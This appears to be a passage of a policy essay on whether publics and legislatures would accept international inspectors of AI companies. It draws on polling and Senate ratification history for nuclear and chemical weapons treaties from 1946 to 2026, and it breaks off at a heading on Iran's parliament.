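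Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, whose party is also nationalist, went further in September 2026 and called for a UN convention on AI. Jahangir and Hendrix report that India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, a member of the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party, instead defended each nation's right to develop models according to its own priorities. His party had objected to international oversight before. After India tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the party's foreign policy adviser, Jaswant Singh, called the non-proliferation regime "nuclear apartheid" because it let five countries keep bombs and sent inspectors to everyone else.

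The Chinese Communist Party builds its policy on sovereignty too. Under Xi's 2023 initiative, countries should respect one another's sovereignty, follow local laws and accept local jurisdiction. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) notes that Beijing has often declined to endorse agreements made outside the forums it prefers, including a 2024 text on military AI that dozens of countries backed. Foreign inspectors could fit these principles only if China invited them and they worked under Chinese law, and officials could then easily obstruct them.

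Governments in poorer countries often object instead that great powers would run the oversight. Pakistan's foreign minister took the calls to slow down seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Nigeria refused to surrender its technological future to "paranoia". Mia Mottley, the Labour prime minister of Barbados, said every state should help shape the rules. Most of these governments want a place in an international body rather than its abolition.

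In 2004, under the left-wing president Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, Brazil put up panels to hide its uranium centrifuges from International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, saying it was protecting trade secrets. The two sides agreed to give inspectors a partial view. In 2008, the government's defence strategy ruled out accepting stricter nuclear inspections until the nuclear powers made progress on disarming. A Brazilian official could apply the same reasoning to an AI treaty that let American companies keep their most powerful models but barred everyone else from building comparable ones.

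### Sovereignty or distrust of elites?

Political scientists often follow Cas Mudde in defining populism as a belief that politics sets an honest people against a corrupt elite. Nationalism is a separate attitude, and a person can hold either without the other. An international agency employs foreigners and highly educated officials, which gives both nationalists and populists reason to object to it. A speech attacking such an agency therefore rarely shows which attitude motivates the speaker.

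Some evidence suggests that the objection is to losing sovereignty itself. Lord Ashcroft polled more than 12,000 voters on the day of Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, and 49 percent of Leave voters said their main reason was that decisions about the country should be made there. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, attitudes to sovereignty mattered more than confidence in the UN. Republicans in the Maryland surveys became more supportive of federal checks on AI companies between 2024 and 2025, but not of the weapons treaty. If they had doubted the treaty only because they distrusted the people in charge in Washington, their doubts should have been easier to overcome.

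Other research gives distrust a larger role. Lisa Dellmuth and Jonas Tallberg found in 2015 that people who have confidence in their own government tend to have confidence in the UN too, which suggests that many people judge international bodies by institutions they know better. Allison Carnegie, Richard Clark and Noah Zucker reported in 2024 that populist leaders share less scientific information with international organisations, and attributed this to suspicion of experts. This matters for AI inspection, which starts with each government declaring its own sites and chips.

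Bannon fits the first explanation. He attacks technology companies as "oligarchs" but would trust a federal agency to control them, so he judges oversight by whether it is national. Trump fits neither very well, because he also opposes most regulation by his own government.

The answer would affect how negotiators design an inspection system. If voters mainly distrusted distant experts, publishing reports and letting members of Congress accompany the inspectors might reassure them. If they mainly objected to global authority, they might prefer a deal between two governments with no permanent agency. American officials would then inspect Chinese sites, though Chinese officials would also inspect American ones.

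## Did past publics agree to let inspectors into their own country?

In March 1946, seven months after Hiroshima, 75 percent of Americans wanted the "world organization" to have inspectors who could search "any property in any country at any time" for signs of atomic bomb making. Each team would have consisted of a Russian, an Englishman and an American. The question came from the National Opinion Research Center (NORC), an academic polling organisation. *The Politics of Failure* (Graham, 1989) includes it in a review of more than 500 surveys from 1938 to 1988. No pollster has asked the public about inspections this intrusive for AI.

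NORC then asked the 75 percent who had agreed to inspectors everywhere a harder question about their own country. Would they let the inspectors search American property if that meant finding out how the United States made its bombs, or would that be going too far? Most Americans supported inspection at home only if at least two in three of this group were willing. The United States was then the only country with the bomb, so a person could want inspectors to hunt for secret bomb factories abroad and still refuse to let a Russian into the American ones.

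### The secret of the bomb

Many Americans highly valued that secret. In June and August 1946, researchers surveyed the public for a Cornell University project funded by the Carnegie Corporation and the Rockefeller Foundation. Eberhart (1947) reported that 98 percent of people had heard of the atomic bomb, but that a third could not say what the United Nations was for, even in terms as general as working for peace. Cottrell and Eberhart (1948) covered the work at book length in *American opinion on world affairs in the atomic age*.

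The interviewers asked the rest whether the UN should control the bomb, and the overwhelming majority opposed it. Most of them took the proposal to mean giving the secret away to foreign countries. Opposing UN control is different from opposing inspectors, but the same reasoning applies to anything that exposes a national advantage. Most of these opponents had just told the interviewer that other countries would be able to make the bomb fairly soon. That should have made the secret worth less to them, yet many saw no connection between the two answers.

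The same public was keen on cooperation in general. People overwhelmingly rejected the idea of the country keeping to itself, and those who knew about the UN thought it should have the power to settle disputes between the United States and other countries. Their support weakened on specific questions, such as the bomb and a loan to Britain. Americans who tell pollsters in 2026 that countries should work together on AI may also be expressing only general support.

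In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous atomic work under an international authority with its own inspectors. In July only 29 percent of Americans had heard of the plan.

### Wanting inspectors and expecting cheats

In November 1946, NORC found that 73 percent of Americans thought the United States should shrink its army and navy if other countries did the same. Only 22 percent thought all countries would agree to this and let inspectors in. At least half the public therefore favoured mutual cuts without expecting all countries to accept both the cuts and inspection.

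Gallup came closer to asking about inspection in April 1954. It told people that Washington and Moscow had both suggested plans to outlaw atomic and hydrogen bombs but could not agree on how to inspect each other's supply of atomic material. Sixty-nine percent wanted to keep trying but accept no plan without the strict inspection the United States was demanding. Thirteen percent would have given up, and about 10 percent would have made concessions on inspection to get a deal.

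Some people also favoured an agreement without inspectors while doubting that the other side would keep it. In June 1955, NORC asked about signing a promise never to use atomic bombs. Fifty-four percent were against it and about 40 percent were in favour. Interviewers then asked some supporters why they would sign when they had just said Russia probably couldn't be counted on. Some thought Russia would be more likely to comply if every country signed. Others said that the United States could break the agreement if Russia did, that signing would show a desire for peace, or that it was better than nothing.

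A generation later the proposal was a freeze on building nuclear weapons. In May 1982, about 72 percent of Americans told CBS News and the New York Times that they favoured one. That March and July, 66 and 68 percent told the Los Angeles Times that the Soviet Union could not be trusted to keep its part of a nuclear agreement. If these polls were all accurate, at least 38 percent of Americans wanted a freeze with a government they did not trust to keep it. That distrust barely changed. The Los Angeles Times found 68 percent again in January 1985 and 66 percent that November. NBC News and its partners asked a similar question seven times from 1978 onwards, and the share who thought the Russians could not be trusted to live up to agreements stayed between 59 and 74 percent.

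Distrust did give opponents one of their two most convincing arguments. In April 1983 the Roper polling company tested twelve arguments for and against a freeze, and 66 percent of people were convinced by the argument that the Soviet Union could not be trusted to comply. The only other argument to convince as many people was that the United States should not sign while the Soviet Union pursued expansionist policies in places such as Afghanistan.

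In October 1987, two months before Reagan and Gorbachev signed a missile treaty with mutual inspections, a polling project called Americans Talk Security asked people whether they agreed that the United States should sign no agreements limiting nuclear arms because the Soviets would not keep their end of the bargain. Fifty percent agreed and 45 percent disagreed. Agreement bias probably inflated the first figure somewhat, but opposition to such agreements was still widespread.

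The options people were given explain much of the difference between 1954 and 1987. In 1954, Gallup offered people who distrusted Moscow a third option, insisting on strict inspection, and most of the public chose it. The 1987 statement gave them only two options, signing or not signing.

### Six countries in 1958

*Inspection for Disarmament* (Melman, 1958), a Columbia University study of whether inspectors could police a ban on weapons production, included a six-country poll designed by the sociologist William Evan. Gallup's American institute and its partners interviewed people in person in five of the countries from 7 to 13 March 1958, and the newspaper *Yomiuri* interviewed people in Japan later that month.

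Interviewers first asked whether people favoured a worldwide organisation that would make sure, "by regular inspections", that no nation, "including Russia and the United States", made atom bombs, hydrogen bombs or missiles. They then asked whether every citizen should have a duty to report secret attempts to make them, and finally whether respondents would themselves report someone in their own country to the organisation's local office.

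| Country | People interviewed | Favoured inspections | Favoured a duty to report | Would report someone | Yes to all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 282 | 92% | 86% | 73% | 71% |
| Japan | 200 | 91% | 80% | 83% | 72% |
| France | 287 | 85% | 74% | 63% | 57% |
| India | 250 | 78% | 71% | 63% | 60% |
| Britain | 1,000 | 72% | 54% | 50% | 44% |
| United States | 1,610 | 70% | 73% | 80% | 56% |

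The smaller samples are less reliable. Interviewers in India covered only two states and Delhi, and just 61 of their 250 respondents were women. In Japan, 43 percent of the sample had finished college. The American and British figures are more reliable, and they are the lowest in the table for inspections.

Those two countries were also the only ones of the six that had nuclear weapons. Evan thought the war explained most of the ranking, because Germany and Japan had lost and wanted peace, while Britain had won and felt safer with its own bombs. The ranking also fits a simpler explanation, that inspectors would have had far more to look at in Britain and the United States. The AI experiment in seven countries similarly found the weakest support for international rules in the United States and China. Two countries in each case is thin evidence, but the pattern appears in polls nearly 68 years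 apart.

The first question also named the respondent's own country only for Americans. French respondents heard the words "no nation, including Russia and the United States", and could easily have pictured inspectors in those two countries rather than in France. The question about reporting involved their own country more directly, since the organisation would have an office in France and expect French people to inform it. In France, 85 percent supported inspections and 63 percent would report someone, a drop of 22 points. The drop was 19 points in West Germany, 22 in Britain, 15 in India and 8 in Japan.

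In the United States it rose by ten points. Evan put this down to respect for the law, because many Americans volunteered comments such as "Law should be obeyed". That may be right, but the wording may have mattered as much. An American in 1958 who heard about "someone" secretly making forbidden weapons would more likely have pictured a communist cell than the US Air Force, and reporting a traitor to an international office is much easier than letting that office inspect your own government.

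The Americans who opposed inspections rarely seem to have been thinking about sovereignty. They repeatedly said that the Russians couldn't be trusted. Evan also put the questions to 76 members of the American Legion, a veterans' organisation that stressed patriotism and military strength, and 53 percent of them favoured the inspections. The sample was small and came only from New York City branches, so a majority of Legionnaires might not have been in favour even in New York, but the result is still far from the near-unanimous rejection one might expect from the speeches of the period. Among 32 members of the Federation of American Scientists, which had campaigned for international control of atomic weapons, 97 percent were in favour.

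None of these people knew how big the inspectorate would be. Elsewhere in the Columbia study, Melman estimated the field staff needed for each kind of site in the United States, from uranium mines to radio factories, and his estimates total about 15,000 to 31,000 people, not counting administrators. He also wanted inspectors to have unrestricted access to places and people. Some of the 70 percent who approved of "regular inspections" would surely have hesitated at an inspectorate that large, with foreigners on every team.

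### Whose sites?

In polls through the 1980s, inspection came to mean inspection of the Soviet Union. Gallup asked in 1983 whether the Soviets would agree to let inspectors into their country, and other pollsters asked in 1984 and 1985 whether the United States should insist on it. In the questions on verification that Graham collected from 1982 to 1988, interviewers regularly asked whether the Soviets would cheat but seldom mentioned Soviet inspectors coming to the United States. Yet the 1987 treaty let Soviet inspectors live near Magna, Utah, for 13 years and watch the gates of a privately run missile plant.

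A poll can therefore find strong support for on-site inspection without testing whether people would accept inspectors in their own country. The best exception is a 2008 poll, which is also the closest thing to evidence of Chinese opinion on the subject. It was conducted by WorldPublicOpinion.org, a University of Maryland project run by Steven Kull, whose group later surveyed opinion on AI. The poll asked people in 21 countries about an agreement to eliminate all nuclear weapons on a timetable. Monitors would check every country, and the question explicitly included the respondent's own. On average, 76 percent were in favour, with 77 percent in the United States, 83 percent in China and 69 percent in Russia. Support was lowest in Pakistan, where 46 percent were in favour and 41 percent opposed.

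The Chinese figure may overstate support for inspection. China has officially favoured abolishing nuclear weapons since its first test in 1964, so respondents who agreed with the proposal were also agreeing with their government. China also had far fewer warheads to give up than the United States or Russia. The question referred to monitoring, which respondents could have taken to mean satellites. Even so, 83 percent is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese people reject outside checks on principle.

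### Stable opinions about things people knew little about

American support for agreements with inspectors was 75 percent in 1946, 70 percent in 1958, 77 percent in 2008 and 77 percent for the AI treaty in the 2024 Maryland survey. The proposals differed, so some of this consistency must be coincidence. But a universal agreement with equal terms and checks seems to appeal to about three in four Americans when a pollster describes it and nobody is campaigning against it.

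This fits Graham's main finding that public attitudes to arms control were relatively stable, although scholars had long described opinion on foreign policy as volatile. He found this stability even though people had extremely little detailed knowledge of the subject, and twice as many knew about nuclear weapons as about the negotiations to limit them. Opinion split more along party lines after the Vietnam War, but he did not think this had caused arms control to fail.

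In his account, public support below 50 percent rarely influences a government, support of 60 to 69 percent usually prevails even against powerful officials, and support of 70 to 79 percent deters opponents from attacking a policy at all. By that scale the AI treaty is already safe, which is hard to believe. Support was as high in 1946 and 1958 but led to no inspections, partly because Moscow also had to agree. The scale was meant for well-known disputes that had run for years, and it makes most sense for support that has already survived some opposition.

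Graham's work is more useful as evidence that the public may not simply follow its leaders. He found no evidence that opinions on arms control spread from the politically active to everyone else, and thought that ordinary people responded directly to events in the news. If he is right, a president who denounced AI inspectors might change fewer minds than a serious accident would. However, a single prompt about China sharply cut support for limits on AI in 2024. By the end of the period Graham studied, people had also had decades to settle their views on the bomb, much longer than they have had with AI.

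### What carries over to AI

Evan warned against taking his results as a forecast. He called two of his questions "novel and hypothetical" and so assumed that people held their answers weakly. He meant the questions about the duty to report, since governments had been debating inspection at the UN for more than a decade. For most people today, an international inspector in a data centre is about as novel as that duty was in 1958.

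Fear may matter more than familiarity. In all six of Evan's countries, people who worried more about nuclear war were more likely to say yes to all three questions. If the same goes for AI, support for inspectors should grow as people become more worried. But people can believe in a danger without worrying about it. In 1946 nearly everyone accepted that the bomb was terribly destructive, yet half the people Eberhart described said they were not worried at all. One of them knew the bomb could destroy cities but was content to "let the government worry about it". Public opinion on AI seems to be at the same stage, since far more voters this year thought AI would probably drive humanity extinct than named it among their top two issues.

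The comparison with AI is harder because the two technologies have different owners. The American bomb belonged to the government, and people thought of it as protecting them. A powerful AI model belongs to a company that many Americans distrust, so they might see an inspector at its offices less as a foreign spy than as a welcome check on the rich. But opponents of inspection would also have that company on their side, with a lobbying budget and property rights to defend. In 1958 Melman could reassure manufacturers that firms kept their lead through research, not by hoarding particular secrets. That is partly true of AI too, but a stolen model is ready to run, whereas someone who had seen inside a gyroscope factory would still have had to build the gyroscopes.

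The old proposals also depended on the public in a way that would be hard to repeat with AI. Melman hoped that ordinary workers would report what inspectors missed. He calculated that a secret force of 200 to 400 long-range missiles would take between 40,000 and 80,000 years of labour, and only one of the thousands of workers needed to report it. In Evan's poll, 84 percent of the 51 scientists and engineers were willing to do so, compared with 69 percent of other people. A forbidden training run might need only a few hundred people, all well paid and many with shares in the company. Their willingness to report it would matter more than the general public's, and nobody has polled them on it.

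Everyone in 1958 knew what a bomb was, and the ban in Evan's question was total, so a 63-foot missile would have been easy to recognize as a violation. Melman conceded, though, that inspectors had no reliable way to check how many warheads a country had already hidden. An AI agreement would probably allow most AI and forbid systems above some amount of computing, a limit that means little to most voters and would have to change as the technology improved. Melman foresaw a similar problem for weapons and thought there was a strong case for letting the international authority decide what was forbidden, but Evan did not ask about that. Voters who would let foreigners count missiles might object to letting them decide, year by year, which computer programs an American company may write.

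## When have legislatures ratified inspection agreements?

The US Senate has consented to treaties that let foreign inspectors into American missile factories, military bases and private chemical plants. In 1999 it rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, under which inspectors might never have visited the United States. Neither opinion polls nor how intrusive the inspections are predicts these votes very well.

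*The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz 2018), a political science study of arms control, includes four of the five vote counts in the table. One passage gives the vote on New START, a 2010 treaty with Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, as 71 to 24. The study's own table gives 71 to 26, as does Voice of the People, which publishes the Maryland group's surveys.

| Treaty | Senate vote | Republicans in favour | Inspections | Public opinion at the time |
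|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | September 1963, 80–19 | 76% | None | About 80% in favour by the vote |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | May 1988, 93–5 | 91% | Resident inspectors at one missile plant in each country, and short-notice visits to listed sites | About three-quarters in favour |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | April 1997, 74–26 | 29 of 55 | Routine visits to declared plants, including private ones, and challenge inspections anywhere | No independent poll comparable to the others |
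| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | October 1999, 48–51, defeated | 7% | On request, if 30 of 51 members of a council agree | 59% in favour, 29% against |
| New START | December 2010, 71–26 | About a third | Up to 18 visits a year to military bases | About two-thirds in favour |

The 1963 test ban treaty passed easily partly because it required no inspectors. Kennedy had wanted to ban all nuclear tests, including underground ones that were hard to tell from earthquakes at a distance. Washington asked for seven inspections a year and Moscow offered three. The negotiators gave up on banning underground tests and banned only tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

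In 1988 US senators wanted more inspection than the negotiators of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty had secured. That May, Senate leaders postponed debate on the treaty because of disputes over what American inspectors could open and examine in the Soviet Union. The debate went ahead only after the two governments settled the details. Soviet inspections in Utah were much less contentious.

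Republican senators' votes seem to have depended more on which president signed a treaty than on its terms. Reagan won nearly every Republican senator for the missile treaty. George H. W. Bush signed the chemical convention a week before he left office, and just over half of Republican senators voted for it. Clinton and Obama signed the two treaties that did worst among Republicans. Five votes can't establish a rule, and the parties also grew further apart over those decades, which may explain some of the pattern.

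### Opening private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for inspecting AI companies, because it lets international officials inspect private firms that are not suspected of violations. Inspectors from an agency in The Hague visit plants that make or use certain chemicals to check that the quantities match what the government declared. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory. The host may cover equipment and negotiate access, but the treaty gives it no right to refuse the inspection.

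In 1984, Vice President Bush presented a US proposal in Geneva for inspections at any time and in any place. Few people expected Moscow to agree, but it did in 1987. By 1991 Washington had retreated to a weaker version, largely because American officials had started to think about foreign inspectors at their own secret sites. Support for inspecting a rival can fade once the rival accepts, and pollsters have not yet tested this with voters in the case of AI.

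Opponents in the Senate, led by Foreign Relations Committee chairman Jesse Helms, had three main complaints about inspection. They said foreign officials would search American businesses without the warrant that the Constitution requires of American police. They also said some of those officials might be spies from Iran or China, and that a soil sample taken outside a factory could reveal how the factory made its products. Finally, they said the worst offenders would cheat or stay out of the agreement.

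The American chemical industry disagreed with opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members made about 90 percent of the country's basic industrial chemicals, had helped negotiators write the rules and had tested them in practice inspections. Its members did not make chemical weapons, so the ban itself cost them nothing. But the convention restricted trade with countries that had not joined, and the association estimated that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. It also wanted people to stop associating its members with poison gas.

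Even so, the treaty nearly failed in the Senate. Clinton's allies withdrew it in September 1996 after Bob Dole, then running against him for president, came out against it. The convention would take effect on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. Spring (1997), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, called that deadline artificial, but missing it would have meant no American inspectors and no seat on the governing council at the start. Clinton also agreed to a reorganisation of the State Department that Helms had long wanted. The day before the vote, Moore (1997), in *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention*, also for Heritage, still thought that opponents had halted the treaty's progress. Dole then endorsed it, saying that new conditions had met his concerns.

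The Senate attached 28 conditions to its approval of the Chemical Weapons Convention. According to the Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification*, supporters and opponents of the treaty had agreed on these conditions, and the Senate dropped five others that would have stopped the president from ratifying. One condition required officials to get an administrative warrant from a judge if a company refused a routine inspection, and a criminal warrant based on probable cause for a challenge inspection. Another barred samples taken in the United States from leaving the country for analysis. Clinton (1997), in *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, said the conditions covered "virtually every issue of interest and concern".

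One of the five rejected conditions would have required the president to refuse inspectors from countries that sponsored terrorism or had broken American non-proliferation law, possibly including China. Other members would presumably have refused American inspectors in return. A similar clause would be the obvious amendment to an AI treaty, and it would defeat the purpose of an agreement mainly between the United States and China.

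Congress added more protections in the implementing law of October 1998. The president may refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, although the treaty allows no such refusal. Companies can claim compensation from the US government if inspectors take their property. Environmental and workplace-safety officials may not join the inspection teams, so that treaty inspections cannot lead to pollution cases. Critics warned that other members would copy the American exemptions, and some members did.

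These safeguards only partly suit AI companies. A ban on taking samples abroad could become a ban on taking training logs or code out of the building. Compensation works less well, since a stolen model might be worth more than Congress would be willing to promise. The power to refuse inspections is the most dangerous term to copy, because if China's legislature adopted the same wording, Beijing could keep inspectors away from whichever data centre they most wanted to see.

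The law also took time, and inspectors did not visit a private American plant under the convention until May 2000, three years after the Senate's vote. With a similar delay for AI, inspectors could end up checking limits that developers had already made obsolete.

Opponents were right on one point, that a weapons treaty could reach into ordinary life. Federal prosecutors used the 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention against Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman who had spread chemicals on the door handles and mailbox of her husband's lover, giving her a minor burn on the thumb. In 2014 the Supreme Court threw out the conviction, holding that Congress had not meant the law to cover such a case.

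Chemical firms supported inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention because it restricted a product they did not sell. An AI agreement would probably restrict the product that the inspected companies care about most. A trade penalty like the convention's might still be useful, and in 2024 scientists proposed something similar, linking market access to an international audit. A company that could not sell its models in Europe or India without accepting inspectors would have a reason to lobby for inspection.

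### Why a popular test ban lost

President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. The treaty would ban all nuclear explosions and check compliance with a worldwide network of sensors and, if enough members of its executive council agreed, inspections of suspicious sites. The United States had stopped testing in 1992.

The Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* gives the most detailed account of the defeat. The association campaigned for the treaty, but it blames its own side almost as much as the opponents. Helms refused to hold hearings until Clinton sent him two other agreements, one of them on global warming. The White House was busy with other matters and appointed nobody to build support. In the summer of 1999, all 45 Democratic senators demanded hearings, and campaigners began pressing for a vote.

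They did not know that Jon Kyl, a Republican from Arizona, was already lobbying his colleagues. By his own account, he had 34 senators committed against the treaty by 14 September, enough to defeat it. On 22 September, White House officials and Democratic leaders considered whether the Republicans might call a sudden vote and thought it unlikely. A week later, the Republican leader, Trent Lott, offered one. After some bargaining over dates, the Democrats accepted, partly because they feared the treaty would otherwise have to wait until 2001.

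Clinton's main lobbying effort started only then. Several Republicans who might have persuaded others to support the treaty, including Richard Lugar, had announced their opposition by the end of the first day of debate. Lugar said that "many senators know little about this treaty". At the last moment 62 senators signed a letter asking to postpone the vote, but Lott needed every senator's consent to change the schedule, and a few refused. The treaty fell 19 votes short of two-thirds.

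Much of the debate was about whether the United States could trust its warheads without occasional test explosions. Opponents argued that engineers needed tests to find defects. The Arms Control Association replies that nuclear tests uncovered fewer than one percent of the roughly 830 defects found between 1958 and 1993. The heads of the weapons laboratories told senators that they could not guarantee success without testing, but wrote the next day that they were confident of it. An AI treaty would invite the same argument, with generals and company engineers testifying that a limit on training might leave American systems unreliable or behind.

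Opponents' main complaint about the inspectors was that the treaty made it too easy to keep them out. Thirty of the 51 council members would have had to approve each inspection, so a country that violated the treaty could block one if it had enough allies on the council.

Estimates of the public majority for the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty ranged from 59 to 80 percent. The Arms Control Association's *Holding the CTBT Hostage in the Senate* reports that Secretary of State Madeleine Albright had told senators that 70 percent of Americans supported the treaty. At an Arms Control Association discussion the day after the vote, a speaker asked whether Republicans could be made to pay for defying "80 percent" of the public. Gallup surveyed 1,005 adults from 21 to 24 October, and Moore (1999), in *Public Supports Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in Principle*, reports that 59 percent thought the Senate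 should have ratified the treaty and 29 percent thought it should have defeated it. When Gallup added the option of withdrawing the treaty and returning to it later, only 44 percent still chose ratification.

The public also paid little attention to the Senate's 1999 vote against the test ban treaty. Pew Research Center's *Senate Test Ban Vote Little Noticed, Less Understood* (1999), based on a poll that began two days after the vote, found that 49 percent had heard of the vote, 26 percent knew that the Senate had rejected the treaty, and 8 percent had followed the arguments very closely. Yet most people in the same poll said it was very important to hear the presidential candidates' positions on the treaty. People may therefore call an issue very important without having noticed the Senate's decision on it.

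The 51 opponents had little to fear from their own voters, whose opinion mattered most to them. In Gallup's poll, Republicans supported ratification by 50 to 39 percent. In Pew's, they split evenly, 37 to 37, on whether the rejection was a good thing. A Republican senator who voted no went against roughly half of his party's supporters on a subject few of them followed, and pleased people like Kyl and Helms, who cared about it a great deal. George W. Bush opposed the treaty in his 2000 campaign and won. The Senate has not voted on the treaty again.

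It is not clear that a better-informed public would have saved the treaty. Gallup found that people who followed the issue closely favoured ratification by 68 to 29 percent, compared with 55 to 29 among everyone else. In Pew's poll, people who had heard the senators' reasons were more likely than others to call the rejection a good thing (35 percent against 21) and slightly more likely to call it a bad thing. In both polls the better-informed group was less often undecided, and in Pew's most of the difference was added support for the rejection.

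### Hawks, doves and the price of a treaty

Kreps and colleagues use a mathematical model and four case histories to explain why Democratic presidents have a harder time with arms control. They did not survey anyone, so the study does not estimate an effect in percentage points.

In the model, a country spends a share *m* of its resources on its military and its rival spends a share *r*. A politician's satisfaction is (1 − *m*) + *g* × *m*/(*m* + *r*). The first part is the share of resources left for everything else. The second is the country's share of the two countries' combined military effort, multiplied by *g*, which is how much the politician cares about being strong (high for hawks, low for doves).

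Suppose both countries spend 20 percent, and a treaty would cut the rival's spending to 5 percent and U.S. spending to 15. A moderate president with a *g* of 0.8 would ideally spend 15 percent if the rival complied but 20 percent if it cheated, so she would sign only if she expected it to comply. A dove with a *g* of 0.45 would ideally spend 10 percent in either case, so he would sign even if his intelligence agencies told him the rival would cheat.

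Most senators don't know what the agencies have told the president. They can infer something from a moderate president's signature but nothing from a dovish president's, so a dovish president needs someone else to vouch for the treaty. In the model, this is a defence specialist in the Senate who knows the facts and is more hawkish than the senator with the deciding vote. The specialist can demand something in return, usually more military spending on things the treaty doesn't cover. Other senators can still believe his endorsement, even though they know about the deal, because he would have demanded much more if he expected the rival to cheat.

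In these four cases, the Republican presidents won Senate approval for arms control more easily than the Democrats. Nixon's 1972 agreement limiting missiles passed 88 to 2, after he agreed to weapons he already wanted. Jimmy Carter, who had talked of eliminating nuclear weapons, needed the support of Sam Nunn, a hawkish Democrat, for a second agreement in 1979. Nunn asked for defence budgets to grow by 4 to 5 percent a year, while Carter wanted 3. Carter had conceded about 4 percent by the time the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, which ended the treaty's chances. George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia passed unanimously, though it relied on an older treaty's inspection system. Obama promised $85 billion over ten years for nuclear modernisation to get New START through. He first sought the support of Senator Jon Kyl, who had organised the 1999 defeat of the nuclear test ban treaty. Kyl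 took part in at least thirty exchanges with the administration but still opposed New START.

The comparison between Bush and Obama is imperfect because Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008 and New START's newly negotiated inspection system gave senators more to argue about. Obama also accepted that some modernisation was necessary, so the $85 billion overstates what he paid for votes.

The same bargain would be awkward for AI, because hawks might ask for more military AI or more government computing power, which the treaty would limit. Kreps and colleagues note that Moscow seems not to have objected to the extra American spending in 1979 or 2010. Beijing might well object if Washington built a large military data centre to win hawks' support for a cap on large training runs. Tighter controls on chip exports would please the same senators, but China would see them as hostile too.

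Survey experiments on voters have tested part of the idea. *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (Mattes and Weeks, 2019) reports experiments in which hawkish leaders were better placed than dovish ones to begin reconciliation with a foreign enemy, though it did not study ratifying a treaty with inspectors. *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien, 2025) accepts that elected hawks have this advantage but argues that it disappears where leaders face no voters, because doves there are freer to act and foreign governments like dealing with them, as Reagan did with Gorbachev. By that reasoning, the best pair for an AI deal would be an American president known for wanting to win the AI race and a Chinese leader who wants an agreement.

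Donald Trump fits the American half of that description better than any Democrat could. If he asked the Senate to admit Chinese inspectors, few senators would suspect that he had always wanted to slow American companies down, though they might suspect other motives, such as wanting a deal for its own sake.

A president can also turn people against a treaty. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* reports a US survey experiment with 1,219 people on the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Reading the US government's arguments against the treaty increased opposition to it, and criticisms about security and the treaty's institutions had the largest effect. An AI inspection agreement could face both kinds of criticism.

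### Thirty-four senators

The 17 least populous states elect 34 senators, enough to block a treaty under the two-thirds rule, and held about 7.4 percent of the population of the fifty states in the 2020 census. Those senators are unlikely to vote together, because they represent Vermont and Hawaii as well as Wyoming and Idaho. A likelier coalition would come from the 17 least populous states that had two Republican senators in September 2026, which range in size from Wyoming to Alabama. Those states held about 13 percent of the population.

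The Senate elected in November 2026 meets in January 2027. The number of Republican votes a treaty would need depends heavily on how many seats the Democrats and their independent allies hold. The table assumes that all 100 senators vote and, generously, that every Democrat votes yes. It also shows the votes needed to end debate on an ordinary law.

| Seats held by Democrats and allies | Republican votes needed for a treaty (67) | Share of Republicans | Republican votes needed for a law (60) |
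|---|---|---|---|
| 47, as in September 2026 | 20 | 38% | 13 |
| 50 | 17 | 34% | 10 |
| 53 | 14 | 30% | 7 |

About a third of Republican senators voted for New START. If the same share voted for an AI treaty, it would pass with 51 Democratic seats and fail by one vote with 50. It would pass in every row of the table if Republicans supported it at the rate they supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, and fail in every row at the rate they supported the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

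Polls of Republican voters give a rough idea of which precedent to expect. In a November 2010 AP-GfK poll, about six in ten Republicans wanted the Senate to ratify New START (Fram 2010, *Public — including GOP — support New START*), and a third of Republican senators voted for it. In 1999, 50 percent of Republicans in Gallup's poll supported the test ban, and 7 percent of Republican senators voted for it. Support was therefore lower among Republican senators than among Republican voters by about 27 points in 2010 and 43 points in 1999.

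In the Maryland survey, 71 percent of Republican voters favoured the AI treaty. If support among the 53 Republican senators is 27 points lower, at 44 percent, 23 of them vote for the treaty and it passes with 70 votes. If it is 43 points lower, at 28 percent, 15 vote for it and it fails with 62. These totals assume that the other 47 senators all vote yes. If Republican voters' support is closer to the 40 percent or so who chose to coordinate with other countries in the Fox poll, the treaty fails with either reduction, with 54 votes or 47.

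This calculation rests on two treaties, both from Democratic presidents, and on polls that asked different questions, and it assumes that the Maryland majority would survive a campaign. Any AI treaty before January 2029 would presumably come from Trump or a Republican successor, which changes the outlook more than the polls do. Of the 15 arms control agreements that Kreps and colleagues list, the Senate defeated one and never voted on another. Democrats signed both. The Senate eventually approved every one signed by a Republican, although it approved two of them only in 1990, more than a decade after they were signed.

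A small but determined group of opponents can block a treaty. Hathaway (2008), an American law professor, describes how such a group kept the Law of the Sea treaty from getting a two-thirds vote for more than a decade. Opponents of the disabilities convention did the same in 2012. Public approval in polls, even of inspections, does little to protect a treaty. In February 2019 the Maryland group found 82 percent in favour of extending New START, which it described to respondents as requiring "extensive inspections", according to Voice of the People. The treaty was extended in 2021, but its inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. It expired in February 2026.

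### Iran's parliament, and ways around a treaty vote

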